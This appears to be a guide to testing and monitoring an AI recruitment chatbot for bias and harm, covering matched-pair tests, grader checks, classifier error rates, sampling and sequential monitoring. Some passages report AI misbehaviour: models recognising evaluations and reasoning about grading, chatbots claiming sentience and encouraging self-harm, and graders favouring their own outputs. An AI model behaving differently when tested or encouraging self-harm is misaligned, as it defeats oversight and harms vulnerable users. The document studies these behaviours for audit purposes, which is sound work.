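Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that favour each side. A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about once in 600 tests. The gap is 3 percentage points (30% of men's versions against 27% of women's), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. When fewer than about 25 pairs differ, an exact version of the test is safer.

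Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the firm had compared 1,000 men's CVs with 1,000 different women's CVs and found the same 30% and 27%, z would have been 1.5, which isn't significant. Ordinary differences between the CVs would have hidden the effect of the name.

Because answers vary, five runs give a steadier result than one. But all five use the same CV, so counting the runs as 5,000 separate pairs could raise the statistic from 10 to 50 without adding any CVs. The firm should combine the five runs for each version into one result before calculating the statistic, for example by taking the majority. It should also run some CVs twice under the same name, as Keita and colleagues did on a small scale, to find out how often the answers differ when nothing has changed.

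For a numerical answer, such as a suggested salary, the firm can average the differences within pairs. If the man's version gets £300 more on average and the differences have a standard deviation of £3,000, the standard error over 1,000 pairs is £3,000 ÷ √1,000, or about £95. The average difference is 3.2 times the standard error, and the firm can read this ratio like a z-score.

### OpenAI's test of users' names

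In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran the first large test of this kind on real conversations. They took 1.1 million prompts that ChatGPT users had written, covering 66 common tasks such as creating a CV or writing a story, and generated new answers as if the users had different names. A second model, GPT-4o, then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype.

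One prompt asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. By chance, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

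The study found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. The later stages of training had reduced the rates roughly 3- to 12-fold.

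The average over random chats is of limited use to a service provider because it includes many requests, such as correcting grammar, where a name is unlikely to affect the answer. A firm whose chatbot gives career advice should test it on career advice. The firm should also supply the name in the same way its own system does, because stereotype rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT had the name in its memory of past chats as when the user had typed it into a profile.

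OpenAI still runs a version of this test. According to the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, the test now compares men's names with women's, using more than 600 prompts that brought out high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the measured gap has been roughly flat. Prompts chosen because they exposed bias in a 2024 model may miss bias in a newer one, and the published result doesn't cover race.

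### What later experiments have found

Low rates in tests that use names are a poor guide to results with other signs of identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. The researchers signalled identity in four ways: a name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and, for race only, African American English.

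Average answers to Black and white users were close to equal when names signalled race, but often differed when dialect or an explicit statement did, and the direction of the gap could change. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely. Across three models and three kinds of advice, eight of the nine combinations had at least two cues that produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the gap from the one most cues supported in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

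*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing only the neighbourhood in a mortgage application affects an AI model's decision. The study used 8,373 real US applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and paired each with a copy set in a mostly white area of the same city with a similar relative income. Four small open models approved or denied each version and gave reasons. Three of the four denied the minority-area version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications set in Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they were set in white areas.

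The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one. A longer list makes reapplying harder because the applicant has to deal with each reason first. A test that counted only approvals would have missed this difference. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood or avoid discrimination didn't reliably help. Across the models, these instructions widened the gap in the use of "Other", the vaguest reason.

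These figures are weak evidence of how often a real lender's system would discriminate, because the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, real lenders had already refused every application in the sample, and the models were small. The result is still a good reason to test explanations as well as decisions.

In hiring experiments, too, the bias found depends on the type of output tested. Keita and colleagues found a salary gap in favour of men that was consistent across models, but the models' job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men. In written recommendations, the models described women with more words for warmth and fewer for drive and competence, though they were largely repeating adjectives already in the CVs. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts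 contained realistic context. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, so a firm shouldn't assume it knows which group a model will favour.

Unequal drafts matter even if a person makes the decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when its bias was only moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

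### What a changed name can and can't show

A name signals sex and ethnicity, but Keita and colleagues note that it also signals education, income and citizenship. If a chatbot gives Tyrone worse advice than Geoffrey, it may be reacting to apparent class as well as race. Testers can reduce but not remove this problem by choosing names that suggest similar social standing.

Richer cues to a writer's race can change other features of a question too. Translating it into African American English, for example, also changes its grammar and formality. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo2 never identified the writers of these translated questions as Black, yet its answers differed more between the translated and standard English versions than the other models' answers did. It was apparently reacting to the language itself. In law, giving people worse answers because of their dialect would look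 more like indirect than direct discrimination, but it would harm them just as much.

Conversely, a model may not infer a user's race from their name. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 9% to 36% of users with typically Black names as Black, depending on the list of names, and 99% of users who said they were Black. A test with names can therefore find no difference in treatment because the cue was weak. That result is still useful if names are the only cue the live system will receive. The recruitment firm's chatbot, however, also receives cues from how candidates write. The firm should test at least two cues that its candidates use and report each separately, since averaging two opposite gaps could hide both.

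Testers should compare one group with another rather than with a blank name, which isn't neutral either. Tonneau and colleagues found that both open models assumed nearly all unmarked users were white. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 steered home-seekers of different races towards different areas, and its default recommendations were closest to those it gave white users.

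#### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over

Many published bias scores come from multiple-choice benchmarks. A typical question describes two people of different ethnicities and asks which one committed a crime, without giving enough information to tell. A model can learn to choose "unknown" every time and still advise women to ask for less pay than men. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and others that compared three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers and the strongest bias in advice on salary negotiations.

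Raman and colleagues argue more generally that tests of a model assume a clearly defined use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. In their example, a transcription model that makes more errors with African American speakers does limited harm in a note-taking app, but in a courtroom its errors can enter the official record. Firms that deploy a model are closer to its users than the developer is, so they are better placed to test for such effects.

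Models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that, in some evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded, but it hardly ever did so in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show. OpenAI hasn't reported that this awareness makes models behave better on name tests, but prompts that look like real work reduce the risk. This is another reason to sample the firm's own tasks rather than download a benchmark.

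### Checking the AI grader

Scoring thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow and exposes private conversations to human graders. Most large tests therefore use a language model to grade the answers, but the model can introduce its own biases.

When Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade pairs of answers and told it which answer had gone to the woman and which to the man, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same when they swapped the labels, even though the same pair can't fit a stereotype both ways. They solved most of this by hiding the labels and asking the grader to work out which answer would stereotypically go to whom. They also asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, because graders can favour whichever answer comes first.

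They then compared the grader's scores with human judgments. For gender, they chose 50 pairs of answers that covered the full range of the grader's scores and paid crowd workers to judge them, with instructions similar to the grader's. They ran similar checks for race.

| Comparison | Correlation between grader and people | How often they agreed on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
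| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the grader's scores rose and fell exactly in line with people's. The grader spotted gender stereotypes well but was unreliable for stereotypes about Hispanic people, so approving it for one kind of stereotype doesn't justify using it for another. Graders from the Llama and Claude families were not substantially better overall. OpenAI's recent system cards still use GPT-4o as the grader and rely on its agreement with human ratings. Keeping the same grader makes scores comparable over time, but a check on 2024 answers doesn't guarantee that the grader scores answers from 2026 models in the same way.

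A model used as a grader may also favour its own answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly preferred themselves when a prompt gave their true names. Telling them to be neutral reduced the effect in GPT-4o from 6.3 standard deviations to about 3.7, which is still very large, and didn't reduce it in Gemini. This bias should largely cancel out in a matched-pair test, because both answers come from the same model. It matters more when a grader compares products from different developers, and the tester should then hide which model wrote each answer.

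High agreement between graders can be less impressive than it sounds. If two graders each passed a random 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The recruitment firm should have a mixed panel of people judge a couple of hundred of its own answer pairs with the names hidden, including plenty that the grader marked as unequal. If the panel's judgments differ from the grader's mainly for one group, the firm shouldn't use the grader for that group.

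### Tests for political slant

Slant tests vary the opinion in a question, whereas matched-pair tests of discrimination vary the person. The simplest slant tests give a model a multiple-choice political questionnaire. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that such questionnaires cover only a small part of what people ask, and miss slant in what an answer emphasises or leaves out. Its own test uses roughly 500 open questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead pairs requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and another for an essay defending a Republican one.

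| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
| What the grader looks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equal depth and helpfulness for both sides; acknowledging opposing views; refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
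| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (better) than GPT-4o and o3 | Even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

On a scale where 0 is objective and 1 is very biased, OpenAI's older models had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. The models showed little bias on neutral questions but more on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed political bias. That figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions, so it offers little reassurance to a firm whose chatbot answers questions on topics such as immigration policy.

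Both companies used their own models to grade their models' answers. Anthropic did more to check whether this skewed the results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a subsample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Claude also gave two competitors slightly higher marks than its own family. These results are decent evidence against crude favouritism, but they don't establish that the graders' verdicts match the public's idea of balance. A study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, described in Harrison (2025), found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers.

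The published scores apply only to the set-ups tested. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses in its own app, and found that such instructions can change the results noticeably. A recruitment firm that writes its own instructions therefore has an untested set-up. Anthropic's test also covers only single answers to single prompts, mostly on US politics. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so the firm can rerun the test on its own set-up.

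US agencies can also run their own tests under GSA's clause, and a supplier that scores well on a published test may still fail them.

A chatbot could pass a slant test and still suggest lower salaries to women, because the test's prompts never vary the user's name. A chatbot that gives every candidate the same one-sided answer about joining a trade union would pass even a perfect matched-pair test on names.

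The two kinds of test overlap where the law protects opinions. In Britain, "religion or belief" can include some philosophical beliefs. If the chatbot gave curter answers to candidates who mentioned such a belief, that could be discrimination as well as slant. The firm would test for this by asking the same question about working hours each time and changing only the belief the candidate mentions.

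## Finding harmful outputs in live use

Matched-pair tests use invented people, and real candidates will ask the recruitment firm's chatbot questions that nobody thought to test. Some of its answers will do harm, and the firm has to decide what counts as harm before it can find them.

### A written list of harms

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, for sensitive conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they describe what such conversations look like and what good and bad replies to them would be. A service provider can write a shorter list for its own service. The recruitment firm's might begin like this:

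| Harm | Harmful output | Similar output that is acceptable | Who must hear of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information that costs someone a chance | Gives the closing date as 14 May when it is 4 May | Says it can't confirm the date and links to the advert | Service manager, same day |
| False statement about a person | CV summary says the candidate was dismissed for theft | CV summary says the candidate was made redundant, as the CV states | Service manager and client, same day |
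| Abuse | Mocks a candidate's spelling | Corrects the spelling when asked | Service manager, next day |
| Dangerous advice | Tells a candidate to stop taking medication before a health check | Suggests asking a doctor | Trained duty officer, at once |
| Failure to refer someone in crisis | Answers a suicidal message with interview tips | Responds to the distress and gives a crisis line | Trained duty officer, at once |

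The third column matters because moderation systems often react to how a message is worded rather than what it does. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recommends testing a definition of harm on contrasting pairs before launch. In one of its examples, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present.

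### The path of a reply

A reply can pass through eight stages. The classifiers in the table are models that score how likely a text is to be harmful.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input check: a classifier reads the candidate's message | Attempts to provoke abuse; open signs of distress | Hints; ordinary questions that will get a wrong answer |
| 2. Generation: the model writes a reply or declines | Requests that the developer trained it to refuse | Its own factual errors |
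| 3. Output classifier: a second model scores the reply | Insults, home addresses, instructions for self-harm | Polite falsehoods; things the reply should have included |
| 4. Block or send: the system compares the score with a threshold | Harmful replies above the threshold | Harmful replies below it |
| 5. Logging: the system stores a record | Nothing by itself, but later stages depend on it | Whatever the firm chose not to store |
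| 6. Sampled human review | Common errors, including subtle ones | Rare harms |
| 7. Complaint | Harms that nobody put on the list; effects outside the chat | People who don't know that AI was involved, or who liked the answer |
| 8. Escalation: a serious case goes to someone who can act | Cases that staff would otherwise close as routine | Cases that no earlier stage found |

An output classifier that reads only the reply can't detect a failure to refer someone in crisis, because a reply that gives interview tips looks harmless on its own. The classifier has to read the candidate's message as well. For factual errors, a simple rule is often better than a classifier. For example, the system could catch a wrong closing date by comparing every date in a reply with the date in the advert.

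### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies in a year and 100 of them are harmful. The output classifier flags 90% of the harmful replies and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 336 hours to check them all. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

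If the system blocks every flagged reply, it stops 90 harmful replies but also withholds 9,999 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if candidates get a link to a human recruiter instead, but it is not worth it if they get no reply and miss the closing date.

The number of flags is also a very bad estimate of the amount of harm. Here the classifier flags 1% of replies, a hundred times the true rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harmful content. They give a standard correction:

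true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.0001, which is the true rate. But if the firm had measured the false-flag rate as 0.99% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.00021, more than double the true rate. For rare harms, the correction therefore needs a more exact false-flag rate than most firms could measure.

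A false-flag rate of 1% is only an assumption, and a strict setting can do much better. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search logs of 391,562 messages. It flagged 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69, leaving only 12 false alarms. They also confirmed 82 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts. However, they read all of the flagged messages but not all of the others, so the figures don't show how many suicidal messages the model missed.

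Stricter filtering flags more harmless text. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this on real posts. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, of which about 0.29% were hateful. No threshold on any classifier tested caught most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from late 2025, caught much of it but with very many false alarms. Many of the errors were tweets that were rude without attacking a protected group, or that quoted hate to discuss it.

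The same classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Among a million tweets, a reviewer who started at the top would find roughly 1,450 hateful ones in the first 32,000, about 16 times as many as in a random 32,000. The researchers conclude that platforms should use classifiers to choose what reviewers read first, and leave the decision about each tweet to the reviewers. These results come from tweets rather than chatbot replies, and newer models may do better, but the advice suits any service where harm is rare and a delay of some hours is tolerable, which rules out messages from people in immediate danger.

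### Languages and dialects

The error rates above are averages, and some speakers get a much worse service. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open moderation systems on test sentences in eleven languages. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The results for two of the larger systems, in four of the languages, were:

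| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Native speakers could usually judge the Arabic sentences correctly. They averaged 86% across the harmful and harmless sentences, while Qwen3Guard 8B averaged about 54%, barely better than guessing. It clearly outperformed a smaller model from the same family in nine languages, but hardly improved on it in Arabic or Hindi. A firm that upgrades its classifier shouldn't assume that all its users benefit.

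Hindi has the fewest false flags in the table but the most missed hate. The system mostly failed to recognise harm in Hindi, so if the firm reported only false flags, Hindi speakers would wrongly seem the best served.

These rates are far higher than they would be in a live service, because the sentences were deliberately difficult. The developers also built both systems to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems, though they didn't test its product. Results on ordinary text are less extreme but still poor. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a rival Polish classifier, found that multilingual models wrongly flagged 16–17% of real Polish prompts.

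Safety filters can also treat dialects of the same language differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters on image generators in five English dialects. One text filter blocked the same harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in standard American English. Random typing errors on the same scale didn't explain the difference. The gaps for Indian English were close to zero. Reclaimed slurs cause similar problems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation models tended to treat a slur as hateful even when they identified it as reclaimed.

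A safety filter can therefore itself cause indirect discrimination. The firm should compare false flags and missed harms across the languages its candidates use. The eleven languages did not include Welsh, so a firm that recruits for a Welsh-speaking call centre would have to write its own test sentences.

Comparing a system's error rates across languages takes a fair number of test sentences. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system makes errors on 10% of sentences in each of ten languages, and the tester uses 100 sentences per language, chance alone will put the best and worst languages about nine percentage points apart. With about 200 sentences per language, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is truly ten points higher.

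### Random samples and rare harms

The simplest way to check the classifier is to have someone read a random sample of replies. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) of containing no harmful replies. A firm that finds none might then wrongly report that the chatbot is safe.

By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* replies contains no harmful ones, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a rate of about 2.996 ÷ *n*.) For 3,000 replies, the limit is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 harmful replies in a million, ten times the real number. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need a sample of 30,000 replies with no harmful ones among them, which would take 500 hours to read at a minute each.

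Pinterest gets more from the same effort by weighting its sample. Each day it gives every item some chance of selection, however low its risk score, and that chance rises with the item's views and risk score. It then corrects for the uneven selection by weighting each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection. The risk score affects only which items get a closer look, so an inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

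The recruitment firm could do this by reading 2,000 of the 10,089 flagged replies and 1,000 of the 989,911 others. It should find about 18 harmful replies among the flagged ones it reads. Each represents about five in the full flagged set, which gives an estimate of 90 harmful flagged replies. A purely random sample of 3,000 would usually contain no harmful replies.

The other 1,000 replies are less informative. They have only a 1% chance of including one of the ten harmful replies that the classifier missed. If they do include one, it counts as 990, and the estimate jumps from about 90 to over 1,000. If they don't, the upper limit from the rule of three is still nearly 3,000 missed replies. Weighted sampling is therefore a good way to find harmful replies to learn from, but it provides only weak evidence that the classifier misses few. The firm can get better evidence by reading more of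 the replies that scored just below the threshold, and by running known harmful examples through the classifier to see how many it catches.

#### A failure that random review would have caught

Reviewing a random sample of outputs works well for finding common errors. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to give business owners information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In 2024 journalists asked it basic questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes how it replied that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

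An ordinary output classifier would have passed these answers, since they were polite and confident. Sampled human review should have caught them. If one in ten answers on employment or housing law was wrong, a random sample of 50 answers on those topics would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong answer. But the reviewer would have needed to know the law, and the list of harms should have included "advice to break the law".

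Escalation failed next, as the city left the chatbot online after its errors became public (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). It was still running in January 2026, when the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 (The Markup, 2026, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*). Air Canada's chatbot had failed in a similar way.

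### When reviewers disagree

Firms judge classifiers against human review, but people often disagree about what is harmful. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, individual reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time on replies that its designers had deliberately placed near the borderline.

Even experts disagree when they rate chatbot replies. The psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, found that two experts agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (a kappa of 0.80) but much less on how far it endorsed them (0.40, with a wide margin of error). Endorsement is harder to judge and probably more important, since a reply that supports a dangerous belief can sound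 kind.

Automated graders can also disagree with human experts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared clinicians with GPT-4o as judges of conversations about suicide risk. The most common disagreement was over replies that the clinicians rated as best practice and GPT-4o rated as having high potential for harm. A firm that relied on such a grader would waste time reviewing good replies and might train its chatbot to stop giving them.

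Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will contain 0.3 harmful replies on average, but a reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful will make about 30 false reports. So two people should judge each suspected case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If they keep disagreeing over one kind of harm, the firm should rewrite that entry in its list of harms. For suicide risk, one reviewer's concern should be enough to escalate the case.

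### Harms that build over a conversation

A classifier that checks one message and its reply at a time could miss harm that is only apparent from earlier messages. Suppose a candidate tells a chatbot that she has been out of work for two years and sees no point in going on. Ten messages later, she asks it to withdraw all her applications and delete her account. If the chatbot confirms that it has done so and wishes her a great day, the classifier might not flag that last exchange.

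Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so much more in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. These people were not typical users, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Claims of sentience may prolong a conversation, or they may become more likely as it goes on.

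*DelusionEval* (2026) rebuilt 677 test conversations from the logs of 18 such users and found that current models still behaved in ways typical of these spirals. Harm can also appear after only a few messages. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the undesirable behaviour appeared only after the first reply, so a monitor that scored only first replies would have missed it.

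The firm should therefore have its classifier read the earlier messages too, and have reviewers sample whole conversations. Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own difficult tests, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. OpenAI gives no starting figure, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

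OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though this doesn't measure how often ChatGPT replies badly. A recruitment chatbot will see fewer such conversations than ChatGPT, but probably still some.

### Complaints and their blind spot

Complaints can reveal harms that the firm did not anticipate. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) calls these "unknown unknowns" and recommends collecting individual reports and analysing them together, as health and aviation authorities do. A single candidate's report that the chatbot told her not to mention her wheelchair may reflect a one-off error, but eight similar reports in a month suggest a pattern that no classifier was set up to detect.

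Many affected people can't complain about AI because they don't know that anyone used it. If an AI-written CV summary falsely mentions a dismissal, the hiring manager reads the summary but the candidate sees only a rejection. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* found that some employers' privacy notices weren't specific or visible enough to tell candidates about automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers that didn't realise they were making such decisions hadn't set up the required safeguards, although many employers had an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection. FE Week's *Computer says no is a huge concern among young people* reports that most candidates say nobody has ever told them whether AI was assessing them.

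Other people know about the AI but don't want to complain. Some users in Moore and colleagues' study were in love with the chatbot that was harming them. At Pinterest, the measured rate of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system has become safer.

To catch harmful outputs it would otherwise miss, the firm can put a "report this answer" button beside each reply and save the conversation with the complaint. It can also include a notice about AI in the rejection email as well as in the privacy policy. Complaint staff should check whether AI played a part even when the complainant doesn't mention it, and hiring managers need a way to report a CV summary that doesn't match the CV.

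### What the logs may contain

Nearly all of this depends on someone being able to read the conversations, and a client may have good reasons to forbid it. Candidates mention illnesses, debts and disputes with former employers. If the client is a hospital or a law firm, the duty of confidentiality is stricter still. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that firms may need people's consent before they can lawfully share activity logs, and that promises of privacy to business customers can block sharing altogether. The firm can choose how much to keep:

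| What the firm keeps | What it can find | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of every conversation for a short period | Harms that weren't on the list; patterns across messages | Most privacy, and the most to lose in a data breach |
| The full text of flagged conversations and a random sample | Known harms; an estimate of how common they are | The ability to check a complaint about any other conversation |
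| Only scores, harm categories, times and model versions | A change in the number of alarms | Any way to tell whether an alarm was right |

The middle option is usually the best compromise for a chatbot that answers routine questions. Even on privacy, the last option is weaker than it looks, because the times and details of a user's activity can be enough to identify them, as Rao and colleagues note of AI agents.

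A client that won't let conversations leave its systems can keep the text and run the classifier there. Its own staff, or the firm's reviewers working inside its systems, can then read the sample and send the firm only totals and anonymised examples. When a candidate complains, the firm can ask her permission to open that one conversation. The client should keep the text for at least as long as it accepts complaints. The contract should name who reads the sample, or each side may assume the other is doing it.

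## Monitoring over time without missing changes or raising false alarms

Interview rates for men and women go up and down from week to week even when the model hasn't changed. If the recruitment firm investigates every dip, its staff will spend most of their time on random variation, but if it waits for overwhelming evidence, more women will lose interviews before it catches a real change.

### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

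A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the firm runs it. If the firm tests each week's applicants separately and the model is fair all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. On average, the firm will have two or three false alarms that year.

A threshold on the impact ratio has the same problem. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women with equal chances, the ratio fell below 0.80 by chance about 15% of the time. If the firm checks groups like these every month, it has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

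Testing the running total instead of each week's applicants doesn't solve this. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely. Li (2026) measured the effect in *Who Drifted* for AI models that grade other models' answers. A common industry method tests recent grades against a baseline after every new observation. On simulated streams in which nothing changed, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

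*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025), a theoretical study of monitoring systems while they run, distinguishes two guarantees. Under a "pointwise" guarantee, the monitor has, say, a 95% chance of being right on any given day, but over a long enough run it is almost certain to be wrong at least once. Under a "uniform" guarantee, it has a 95% chance of being right every day of the run. A firm that acts the first time its monitor shows a problem needs a uniform guarantee.

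A firm that tests weekly can keep its yearly risk of a false alarm below 5% by dividing the 5% by 52, which means requiring a z-score of about 3.3 each week. But this judges each week alone and ignores the evidence from earlier weeks. If 200 men and 50 women apply each week, with interview rates of 50% and 38%, a typical week gives a z-score of only 1.5, so the gap could continue for months without an alarm.

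### The betting test

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapted a method that lets a firm look at the results as often as it likes. It imagines a sceptic who bets that the model is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on one man and one woman at a time:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (man's outcome − woman's outcome)]

An interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. With a stake of 0.2, the possible results are:

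| Result for the pair | Wealth multiplied by | Chance if both rates are 50% | Chance if the rates are 50% and 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the man gets an interview | 1.2 | 25% | 31% |
| Only the woman gets an interview | 0.8 | 25% | 19% |
| Both or neither do | 1 | 50% | 50% |

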